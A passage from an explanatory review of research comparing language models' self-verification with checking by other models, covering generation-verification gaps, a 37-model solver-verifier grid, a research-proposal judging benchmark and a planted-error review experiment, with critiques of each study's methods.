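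Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or shrinks as generation continues. The term *J*ₜ describes how the state at step *t* responds to a small change in the previous state, and the product of these terms over all steps describes what happens to the disturbance. The product's spectral radius *ρ*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether applying the product repeatedly makes the disturbance fade (*ρ* below 1) or persist. Their theorem states that a blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. They report values of 1.08 to 1.42 for text models with large blind spots, and 0.74 to 0.91 for models trained by reinforcement learning, which had small blind spots.

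The same theory is supposed to explain the effect of "Wait". A correction word should work if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). But this threshold is zero or negative when *ρ* is 1 or more, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call it vacuous there. They check "Wait" at *ρ* = 0.95, where under their own theorem there is no blind spot to remove. In the proof, they also derive an upper limit on the word's effect and then treat it as a lower limit without a clear justification. The proof assumes that an internal error arises from the model's own computation, whereas Tsui inserted the error as ready-made text in both versions of the experiment. The reported link between *ρ* and the blind spot may still be useful, but it does not show that one causes the other, since the two groups of models also differ in training.

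### Self-verification as a confidence signal

A self-check can be useful without correcting anything if it indicates which answers to trust. It should then be compared with signals the model already produces while answering. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* made this comparison with five small open models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). Each model scored the answer options by the log-probabilities it assigned to their tokens, which one baseline averaged and the other summed. Self-verification needed a further pass, in which the model gave its chosen answer a P(True) score.

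The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would give a probability of 0.5.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
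| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Self-verification looks much better than the average on the science questions. For Qwen-7B, its lead was 0.33 over the average but only 0.13 over the sum, which takes no extra computation. On TruthfulQA, the sum beat self-verification for every model, and TinyLlama tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones when checking itself. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since the DeepSeek model is about as large as Qwen-7B but was among the weakest at self-verification.

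When science answers were ranked by Qwen-7B's self-check, 27% of the top 80% and 12% of the top half were wrong. The error rates were 36.9% and 36.2% when ranked by the averaged score, and 23.5% and 14.8% when ranked by the summed score, so the self-check beat the sum only in the top half. This comparison is slightly unfair to the self-check, which had to judge answers chosen by the averaged score, while the summed score chose its own. A fairer experiment would choose answers by the sum and then have the model check them. Still, a study that had a different model do the checking and compared the result only with the average could credit the second model with a gain that was available from the first model's own probabilities.

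### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-checking can only help if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a team led by a different Song from the author of the fresh-session studies, measured this difference directly. With *f* for the generator and *g* for the verifier, they defined the generation-verification gap as:

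gap(*f*, *g*) = accuracy of *f*'s answers after filtering by *g* − accuracy of all *f*'s answers

For a verifier that accepts or rejects, this gap is close to verifier gain, and setting *g* equal to *f* gives the value of self-assessment. By definition, the filtering happens within each question, so a model can't widen its gap just by rejecting its answers to hard questions. The team also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. They sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants.

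On maths problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every checking method. With suitable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer errors to remove and those are harder to spot.

The type of task mattered as much as the size of the model. On trivia questions, Qwen-2-72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers added less than one point. Song and colleagues reason that a model that never learned a fact has little to check it against. Filtering should help more with sudoku, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2-72B solved only 8.8% of 4-by-4 puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. But the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular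 model.

More recent work complicates the result on facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor recall the least-covered facts, could recognise but not recall better-covered ones, and could do both once coverage was high enough.

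The two findings are compatible because they involve different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model could reject a wrong name that someone else suggests and still accept the wrong one it came up with. Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in recognition. When they retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. In cross-evaluation, a model retrained this way could accept another model's outdated answer even though it would not give that answer itself.

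Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier one at a time. The gaps were larger for verifiers with more pretraining computation and smaller for stronger generators. So if a larger model checks a model's work better than the model itself does, the larger model's strength could explain the whole difference. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's proposed explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to correct. If so, a low correction rate does not necessarily mean that a model checks poorly.

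A second prompt can provide some of the diversity that people seek from a second model. Song and colleagues compared asking for a "correct" or "incorrect" label with asking for reasoning followed by a score, and found that the results overlapped less than expected. For Qwen-2-1.5B, the label gave a gap of 5.3 points, the score gave 2.8, and keeping only answers that passed both checks gave 7.7. Requiring answers to pass both checks is also a stricter filter, which may explain part of the gain.

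Repeating the process has limits. When the team trained models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. Further progress would need new information, which could come from a verifier with different knowledge.

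### Training models to verify themselves

Developers can also train models to check their work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded one version for solving maths problems. The other version also solved problems, but they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its solutions were right. The training batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by accepting everything.

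Training models to verify their own answers also improved their solving, though training them to solve did little for their self-verification. Averaged over six maths tests, the models trained only to verify scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% from smallest to largest, against 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained only to solve. They also used fewer tokens than the models trained only to solve, about a quarter as many at 7 billion parameters. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%. The middle model scored 29.4%, about the same as with verification training alone.

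The skill also carried over to another model's work. Chen and colleagues had each version judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and counted how often the verdict was right:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to self-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model gained almost 17 points. At 7 billion parameters, though, self-verification training was only 0.7 points better than training on solving, and larger models might show no advantage. The solutions also came from a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek's outputs, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to an unrelated family. The figures are verdict accuracies, which don't show how many wrong answers the verifiers accepted, and that number matters more for verifier gain.

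Chen and colleagues then combined the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers with a majority vote over those answers. Before training, the verdicts lowered the vote's accuracy on one test, Minerva, from 14.3% to 10.7%, and made almost no difference on three others. After self-verification training, the verdicts no longer lowered accuracy on Minerva, and they raised it by 1.2 to 3.4 points on the other three tests. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounted to one more correct answer out of 30 problems.

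How well a model checks its own work can therefore change with training. A second model that checks the original Qwen's work better than Qwen does might add nothing once the developer has trained Qwen to verify. The second model may also have had such training. A fair test of cross-evaluation needs current models for both the self-check and the cross-check, each with a prompt and a place in the conversation that let it check as well as it can.

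## Experiments that pair every solver with every verifier

A direct way to compare self-assessment with cross-evaluation is to have every model in a group check every model's answers, including its own. A team at New York University did this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from models in other families. However, strong verifiers checking weak solvers could produce the same pattern even if every model judged its own answers as well as it judged other models' answers.

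### How the grid worked

Anyone can download the 37 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, and the other 21 have had post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Most of the results concern these 21, which belong to four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Each of the 21 models acted as both solver and verifier, which gives 441 pairings.

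Six of the nine problem sets were existing tests of school-level maths (GSM8K), competition maths (AIME), common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the natural and social sciences. The team generated the other three, with 1,000 puzzles in each. Models had to fill 12 blank cells in a sudoku grid, multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions (3SAT).

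The verifier received the problem, the solver's answer, and a prompt that cast it as a teacher evaluating a student's work. It reasoned step by step and then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt was the same whichever model had written the answer, so a model checking its own work was shown it as a student's, outside the original conversation. This removes several of the confounds in the coat example, including differences in prompt and context. It also means that the blind spot Tsui measured can't explain the results, because that blind spot depends on the error being in the model's own turn.

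For each verifier, the team averaged its results separately for its own answers, answers from the rest of its family, and answers from other families. The family labels are rough because DeepSeek made its four models in this study by retraining Qwen models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. As a result, 188 of the 324 pairings between different families join two models with Qwen ancestry. If shared ancestry makes a verifier less effective, the cross-family averages understate the benefit of using an unrelated verifier.

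### Checking verifier gain against real resampling

The team compared pairs by verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. Since this measure assumes unlimited attempts, the team also ran the resampling loop. For this test, they used the three smallest post-trained models from each family, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and paired each of the 12 solvers with each of the 12 verifiers. The solver kept answering a problem until the verifier accepted an answer or the solver had made ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, the program kept the last one.

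Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more in practice. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because verifier gain describes the limit of endless resampling. Verifier gain can also be calculated from a single round of verdicts, so using it to rank pairs takes little compute.

But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size. If every pair had achieved half its predicted gain, the correlation would still have been perfect. Uneven difficulty could produce such a shortfall, as in the earlier example of a solver that found half the questions much harder.

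### What the grid showed

Models that solved more problems also tended to give more accurate verdicts. Larger models were consistently better at accepting correct answers but not at rejecting wrong ones, and in several cases they were worse at rejecting them. More accurate solvers accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families.

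Verifier gain was smallest when models verified themselves, slightly larger when the verifier came from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. More accurate models gained no more from self-verification than less accurate ones did. The contrast was sharpest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained very little from self-verification, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 could somewhat improve their own results. The team recommends preferring verifiers that "think differently" from the solver and not using strong reasoning models to verify themselves.

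### Strong verifiers and weak solvers

The averages do not adjust for how accurate the solvers were. To see why this matters, suppose there are only two models, from different families. Model S solves 90% of problems and, as a verifier, accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Model W solves 50% of problems and accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. These acceptance rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer, so neither model favours its own work. The verifier gains are:

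| | Answers by S | Answers by W |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by S | 8.8 points (self) | 40.5 points (cross) |
| Checked by W | 2.6 points (cross) | 8.3 points (self) |

Self-verification adds 8.6 points on average, and cross-verification adds 21.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from S checking W, because W makes many errors and S is good at catching them. The example also reproduces two of the team's other findings. The stronger model gains barely more from checking itself than the weaker one does, but it is far more useful as a verifier for a model from another family.

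Anyone using S would still do better to let S check itself, since W would add only 2.6 points. The team's averages hold the verifier fixed and vary the solver, so they indicate which solvers a given model is most useful for checking. But someone choosing a verifier usually has one solver and several possible verifiers.

The false acceptance rates are harder to explain this way. They count only wrong answers, so they don't depend directly on how many answers a solver gets right. In the example, S accepts fewer of its own errors than W does, whereas in the real grid the stronger models accepted more of theirs. A bias towards familiar reasoning would have this effect.

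Another possibility is that the errors a strong solver still makes are harder for any verifier to detect. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy problems and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones. It would accept half the errors of a strong solver that fails only on hard problems, but 30% of the errors of a weaker solver whose errors are split equally between easy and hard problems. The verifier would then seem more lenient towards the stronger solver, even though its acceptance rate at each difficulty level is the same for both.

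A better comparison would take one solver's wrong answers and test whether that solver accepts more of them than equally accurate verifiers from other families do. The grid should contain the verdicts needed for this, since every verifier checked every solver. Having two models each check both models' answers would also cancel out any difference in their overall strength as verifiers.

### Similarity between solver and verifier

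If similar reasoning makes verifiers lenient, false acceptance should rise with the similarity between two models, even when they come from different families. The team tested this with the 12 models from the resampling experiment, which gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. A separate text model converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then measured how closely each pair's embeddings matched, averaged over all the problems. For example, two solutions to the coat problem that both treat the price changes as cancelling out would match closely.

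Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain fell significantly as similarity increased, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

The team measured similarity rather than assigning it, so something else about the pairs, such as the models' accuracy, could explain the trend. Two strong models often reach the same right answer and so write similar solutions, and a strong solver leaves less room for improvement. The 108 pairs also provide less evidence than 108 independent pairs would, because each model appears in 18 of them.

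*When Does Verification Pay Off?* addresses part of this problem with a second analysis in its appendix. It measures similarity by the average log-probability that a verifier assigns to each token of a solver's text, which is higher when the text is closer to what the verifier would write. Most verifiers assign higher probabilities to Llama 3's short, conventional answers than to DeepSeek's long chains of reasoning, regardless of how similar the verifier is to either model. The analysis therefore subtracts each solver's average across all verifiers. It then mostly compares verifiers on the same solver's answers, which should remove most of the effect of solver accuracy.

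Across families, higher log-probability still went with more false acceptance (slope +0.459) and lower verifier gain (−0.183). Within families, false acceptance also rose (+0.238), but gain rose slightly too (+0.043). The cross-family result is the study's best evidence that similarity itself matters, but differences between verifiers could also contribute, since a model that assigns high probabilities to most text might also accept most answers more readily. To test this, researchers could train copies of a single verifier to write more or less like a particular solver, then count how many of that solver's wrong answers each copy accepts.

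### Post-training and spontaneous checks

The team also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training improved solver accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. As verifiers, the post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. Gains from cross-family verification increased, especially for Qwen3.

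Solver accuracy could again explain part of the result, since a model that solves many more problems has fewer of its own errors to catch. Post-training also changed which solvers counted as cross-family, because the team treated a base model and its post-trained version as different families. The other families included the strong post-trained Qwen3 models when the verifier was a base Qwen3 model, but the weak base models when it was a post-trained one. Weaker solvers leave more errors to remove, so this change alone could have raised the cross-family gain.

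The team hypothesizes that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving the problem. To test this, the team searched the solvers' outputs for 17 words and phrases, including "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

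These phrases are an imperfect sign of checking, because a model can write "wait" without having found an error, and a long output is more likely to include one of the phrases by accident. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the evidence linking spontaneous checking to verifier gain comes from only four families. The two that checked most were also particularly accurate solvers, which would have lowered their self-verification gains regardless of checking. A more direct test would use instructions or training to reduce checking during solving, then measure whether a separate self-check becomes more useful.

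If the hypothesis is right, the grid compares a repeat check by one model with a first check by another. The errors left in a Qwen3 answer are often ones Qwen3 has already had a chance to correct. A different model might catch more of them because its misses overlap less with Qwen3's, as in the earlier calculation for two reviewers, even if Qwen3 has no preference for its own reasoning.

These findings also may not fully apply to today's leading models, which are much more capable than the ones in the grid. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability that newer models no longer show, while those that lasted mostly concerned preferences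 and judgement. Verifiers' tendency to accept similar solutions may therefore last longer if it comes from a bias than if they lack the skill to find the errors.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Verification also helped more on school-level maths, competition maths, sudoku and 3SAT than on the other tasks in all three settings. For sudoku and 3SAT, the team draws on the theory of computation to explain that solutions are easier to check than to find. To check a completed sudoku, a verifier only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. To check a 3SAT answer, it puts the proposed values into the conditions and sees whether they all hold. Finding a solution, even with the best known methods, can take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

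There is no such shortcut for factual questions, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Song and colleagues had found the same contrast for self-verification.

The exponential search probably mattered less in this experiment than in theory, because the puzzles were small. The largest 3SAT problems had eight variables and eight conditions. A solver could try all 256 combinations, and about a third of random guesses would succeed. The verifier more likely had an advantage because checking follows a short, fixed routine, with no need to decide what to try next.

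Matrix multiplication has a shortcut for the verifier, although the team counted it among the tasks that have none. Freivalds' algorithm multiplies the matrices by a random vector and compares the results, which takes less work than recomputing the product. It can miss an error, but each repetition with a new random vector makes this less likely. The verifier's prompt did not suggest the method, and a model that recalculates every entry does as much work as the solver did. The value of verification can therefore depend on how the model checks as well as on the task.

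Tasks that were easier to solve tended to give larger gains when models checked other models' answers, but not when they checked their own. AIME was an outlier, which the team thinks may be because some models had been trained on similar problems. The problems date from 1983 to 2025, and many have long been public. A verifier that has memorized the answer can give the right verdict without checking the working, so success on such problems may not carry over to new ones.

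### Research proposals, which have no answer key

A program can mark the answers to all nine of these tasks, but it can't mark a research proposal, whose value may not be clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human judgement has to stand in for the correct answer on such tasks, as Anthropic explained when it announced the benchmark in August 2026. Because people often disagree, the benchmark uses cases where they are more likely to agree.

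Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The scores matched the preferences on 77% of pairs, excluding ties.

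The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 were within the margin of error for random guessing, about 10 points either side of 50%. The 60% score is weak evidence of skill, since the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 independent pairs would typically score about that much. Better evidence that Fable 5 had some ability is that longer reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both formats.

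The human figure also needs care because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model judged alone. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question. Those were not the benchmark's 92 pairs, so the 53% figure does not show how well researchers working alone would have done on the benchmark. But it suggests that part of the gap between people and models may come from the discussion and the choice of pairs.

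Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. For the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three more correct choices.

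Using a judge from another developer did not visibly help. Claude Opus 4.6 had written both proposals in every pair, so the models from OpenAI, Google and other companies were all doing cross-evaluation. The only model that scored clearly above chance, Fable 5, came from the same developer as the generator. However, 92 pairs are too few to reliably detect a difference of several points. The test was also harder for Opus 4.6 than an ordinary self-check, because it had already filtered the proposals for quality, so weak proposals it could recognise were less likely to reach the benchmark.

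Models do much better at research judgements that experiments can test. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designed experiments on eight AI research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The contrast with TASTE fits the idea that models judge research better when they can learn from measured results. But the tests also used different models and required different skills, since Opus 5.5 designed its own experiments and the models in TASTE chose between finished proposals.

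## A planted-error experiment comparing ten ways to review

The verifiers in the grid gave one verdict on each answer. A reviewer's list of errors is harder to score because normally nobody knows how many errors there are to find, so researchers plant errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song collected reviews of Claude Opus 4.6's work, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found far more errors than two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different reviewers.

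### The artifacts and the conditions

Claude wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude also inserted the errors, in separate sessions. It gave each artifact a false fact, a contradiction, something that would not work in its intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. In Song's examples, one program counted Saturdays as business days because its weekend check caught only Sundays, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

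Claude reviewed the artifacts in four of the ten conditions. The other six used GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song labelled GPT-5.4 top-tier, Gemini 2.5 Pro capable and Gemini 2.5 Flash lightweight, based on how the companies position them, and did not measure their skill as reviewers.

| Condition | Session | Sees the original request | Reviewer | Repetition |
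|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | Where Claude wrote the artifact | Yes | Claude | Single pass |
| Second same-session pass | Where Claude wrote the artifact | Yes | Claude | Second pass, first one in view |
| Fresh session with request | New | Yes | Claude | Single pass |
| Fresh-context review | New | No | Claude | Single pass |
| Outside review with request (3 conditions) | New | Yes | GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro or Gemini Flash | Single pass |
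| Outside review without request (3 conditions) | New | No | GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro or Gemini Flash | Single pass |

Song calls fresh-context review "Cross-Context Review". The reviewer receives the artifact and a standard list of things to check, but none of the conversation, reasoning or instructions behind the work. In theory, the reviewer has no earlier decisions to defend and far less text to read. Song's version also excludes the original request, which fresh-context review doesn't have to do, and this exclusion is the confound noted earlier.

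Each condition covered every artifact three times, which makes 90 sessions per condition and 900 in all. A program then matched the findings to the planted errors. Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Ten scores and one significant difference

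Song calculated each measure per session and then averaged the results, so the F1 scores below differ slightly from those calculated from the average precision and recall beside them.

| Condition | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4, without request | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini Pro, without request | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
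| Claude, fresh-context review | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini Flash, without request | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini Pro, with request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini Flash, with request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, fresh session with request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second same-session pass | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Of the nine conditions compared with fresh-context review, only the second same-session pass differed significantly (adjusted *p* = 0.011). GPT-5.4's lead of 3.7 points was not significant. A test on 30 artifacts can easily miss a difference of a few points, so the other eight conditions may still differ from fresh-context review.

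The 90 sessions in each condition are repeated reviews of the same 30 artifacts, so Song compared averages per artifact. This choice can affect whether a difference is statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result* (Kwon, 2026) tested review pipelines on eight pieces of code, three times each. Treating the 24 results as independent gave two significant differences, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.019. When Kwon treated each piece of code as the unit, the values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109.

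Song first reported that fresh-context review beat ordinary same-session review (*p* = 0.008), but that result came from the first of three runs. Fresh-context review had an F1 of 37.2% in that run and only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, while same-session review scored 25.7% and 28.6% in its two usable runs. Averaged over runs, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.26).

Even the one significant result may have another explanation. For the second same-session pass, Song told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. These reviews averaged 5.5 findings, about as many as single same-session reviews (5.6), which suggests Song scored only the second list. If so, the condition lost credit for errors Claude had already reported and had reason not to repeat.

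The table also makes the lightweight reviewer, Gemini Flash, look worse than it may be. Flash scored 24.0% with the request, against 28.6% for Claude without it. With the request, Claude scored 23.8%. Without it, Flash scored 27.0%, 1.6 points below Claude. GPT-5.4 led Claude by 8.5 points when both saw the request and by 3.5 when neither did. These matched comparisons come closer to testing the model alone, although the reviewers still ran under different system instructions.

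### Coverage by two reviewers

To measure what two reviews find together, Song counted the planted errors that at least one of them matched, using the first run of each condition and reviewers that had not seen the request. Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, including 35 that both found:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7% of 150

Two fresh-context reviews by Claude matched 64 errors, or 42.7%. The mixed pair matched 14.0 percentage points more, a significant difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, adjusted *p* = 0.006). GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 errors that the first Claude review had missed, while a second Claude review caught only 8.

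However, GPT-5.4 alone matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so its strength alone could explain the gain. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 artifacts where none of the sessions involved had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3, adjusted *p* = 0.184).

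Most of the 14-point advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4's strength. The interval includes both a useful benefit from mixing models and no benefit.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers with their catch rates would together have matched about 96 errors. They matched 85, which implies a correlation of 0.31 between their catches. The headline comparison also depends on which runs are paired, because Claude matched 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh-context runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs covered between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, and the headline figures are the best result of each kind. Adding Gemini Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

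Coverage also doesn't account for extra false alarms. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, pooled two fresh-context reviews by Claude of the same artifacts. Recall rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%. Part of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring, which counted repeated findings against precision. Without repeats, the share of findings that matched a planted error would still have fallen from about 34% to 24%. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews gave an F1 of 39.3%.

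Pooling different models can have the same drawback. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered F1 on 150 code-review samples. The models mostly found the same bugs, and the second one added its own false alarms. Song doesn't give the combined precision of the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair, so it is unclear how many extra false alarms come with the additional coverage.

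### Overlap within and between models

Song measured overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that either found. For the headline pair this is 35/85, or 41.2%. If the two reviewers had been independent, their catch rates would have given an overlap of about 25%. Averages over many pairs of sessions show more overlap within a model than between models:

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
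|---|---|
| Two same-session reviews by Claude | 61.8% |
| Two reviews by GPT-5.4 | 59.3% |
| Two reviews by Gemini Flash | 55.1% |
| Two fresh-context reviews by Claude | 52.2% |
| Claude fresh-context and Claude same-session | 59.9% |
| Claude fresh-context and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude fresh-context and Gemini Flash | 36.5% |

Starting a new session did not noticeably change which errors Claude found, but changing the model did. However, overlap, like correlation, can also be low because one reviewer finds more errors than the other.

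Changing the prompt can also make the findings more varied. In a small side study, Song had three models audit two software libraries for security problems, with each model playing the roles of attacker, defender and software architect. Findings overlapped by an average of 22.8% between roles played by the same model and 15.2% between models playing the same role. Nobody checked which findings were real, so some of the variety may come from differing false alarms.

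### Code and documents

The overall scores conceal a reversal between types of artifact. The table gives F1 for four of the conditions.

| Artifacts | Claude, fresh-context | GPT-5.4, without request | GPT-5.4, with request | Gemini Pro, without request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| Documents | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% |

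Claude's fresh-context reviews beat all six outside conditions on code, but every outside condition beat every Claude condition on documents. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its structure better, while an outside model brings different expectations about what a document should contain. These explanations are conjectures, and Song did not test the category differences for significance. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 with the request on code came from precision. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched one (35.6% against 46.9%).

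The scoring may partly explain Claude's weakness on documents. The matching program compared the words in each finding with a Korean description of the error. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews were in English, so they could lose credit for errors they had correctly described. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, about 95% of the output was in Korean, and the matching program could handle Korean word endings. In that study, fresh-context Claude scored higher on documents (44.6%) than on code (35.4%).

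These scores can't be compared with GPT-5.4's, which come from the older matcher. Language can't be the only cause, since Claude's same-session reviews were mostly in Korean and scored only 22.3% on documents. Still, the reversal is weak evidence for a rule that Claude should review code and an outside model should review documents.

### False alarms from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge

An outside reviewer can mistake something unfamiliar for an error. Song sorted the outside models' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of them, or 9.4%, to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist. This risk is greatest when the generator has learned about something missing from the reviewer's training data.

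The other 90% of false alarms had different causes, and Song did not classify Claude's false alarms in the same way, so the figures don't show how much changing the model adds to the problem. Nobody checked the keyword sorting by hand. Some of the "false alarms" may be real defects, because any finding that did not match a planted error counted as false.

The outside reviewers' false alarms were also harder to filter out by severity, because 54.7% were labelled major or critical, compared with 28.2% of Claude's. A developer who checked only findings with those labels would still have to investigate many false alarms from the outside reviewers.

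### Withholding the request

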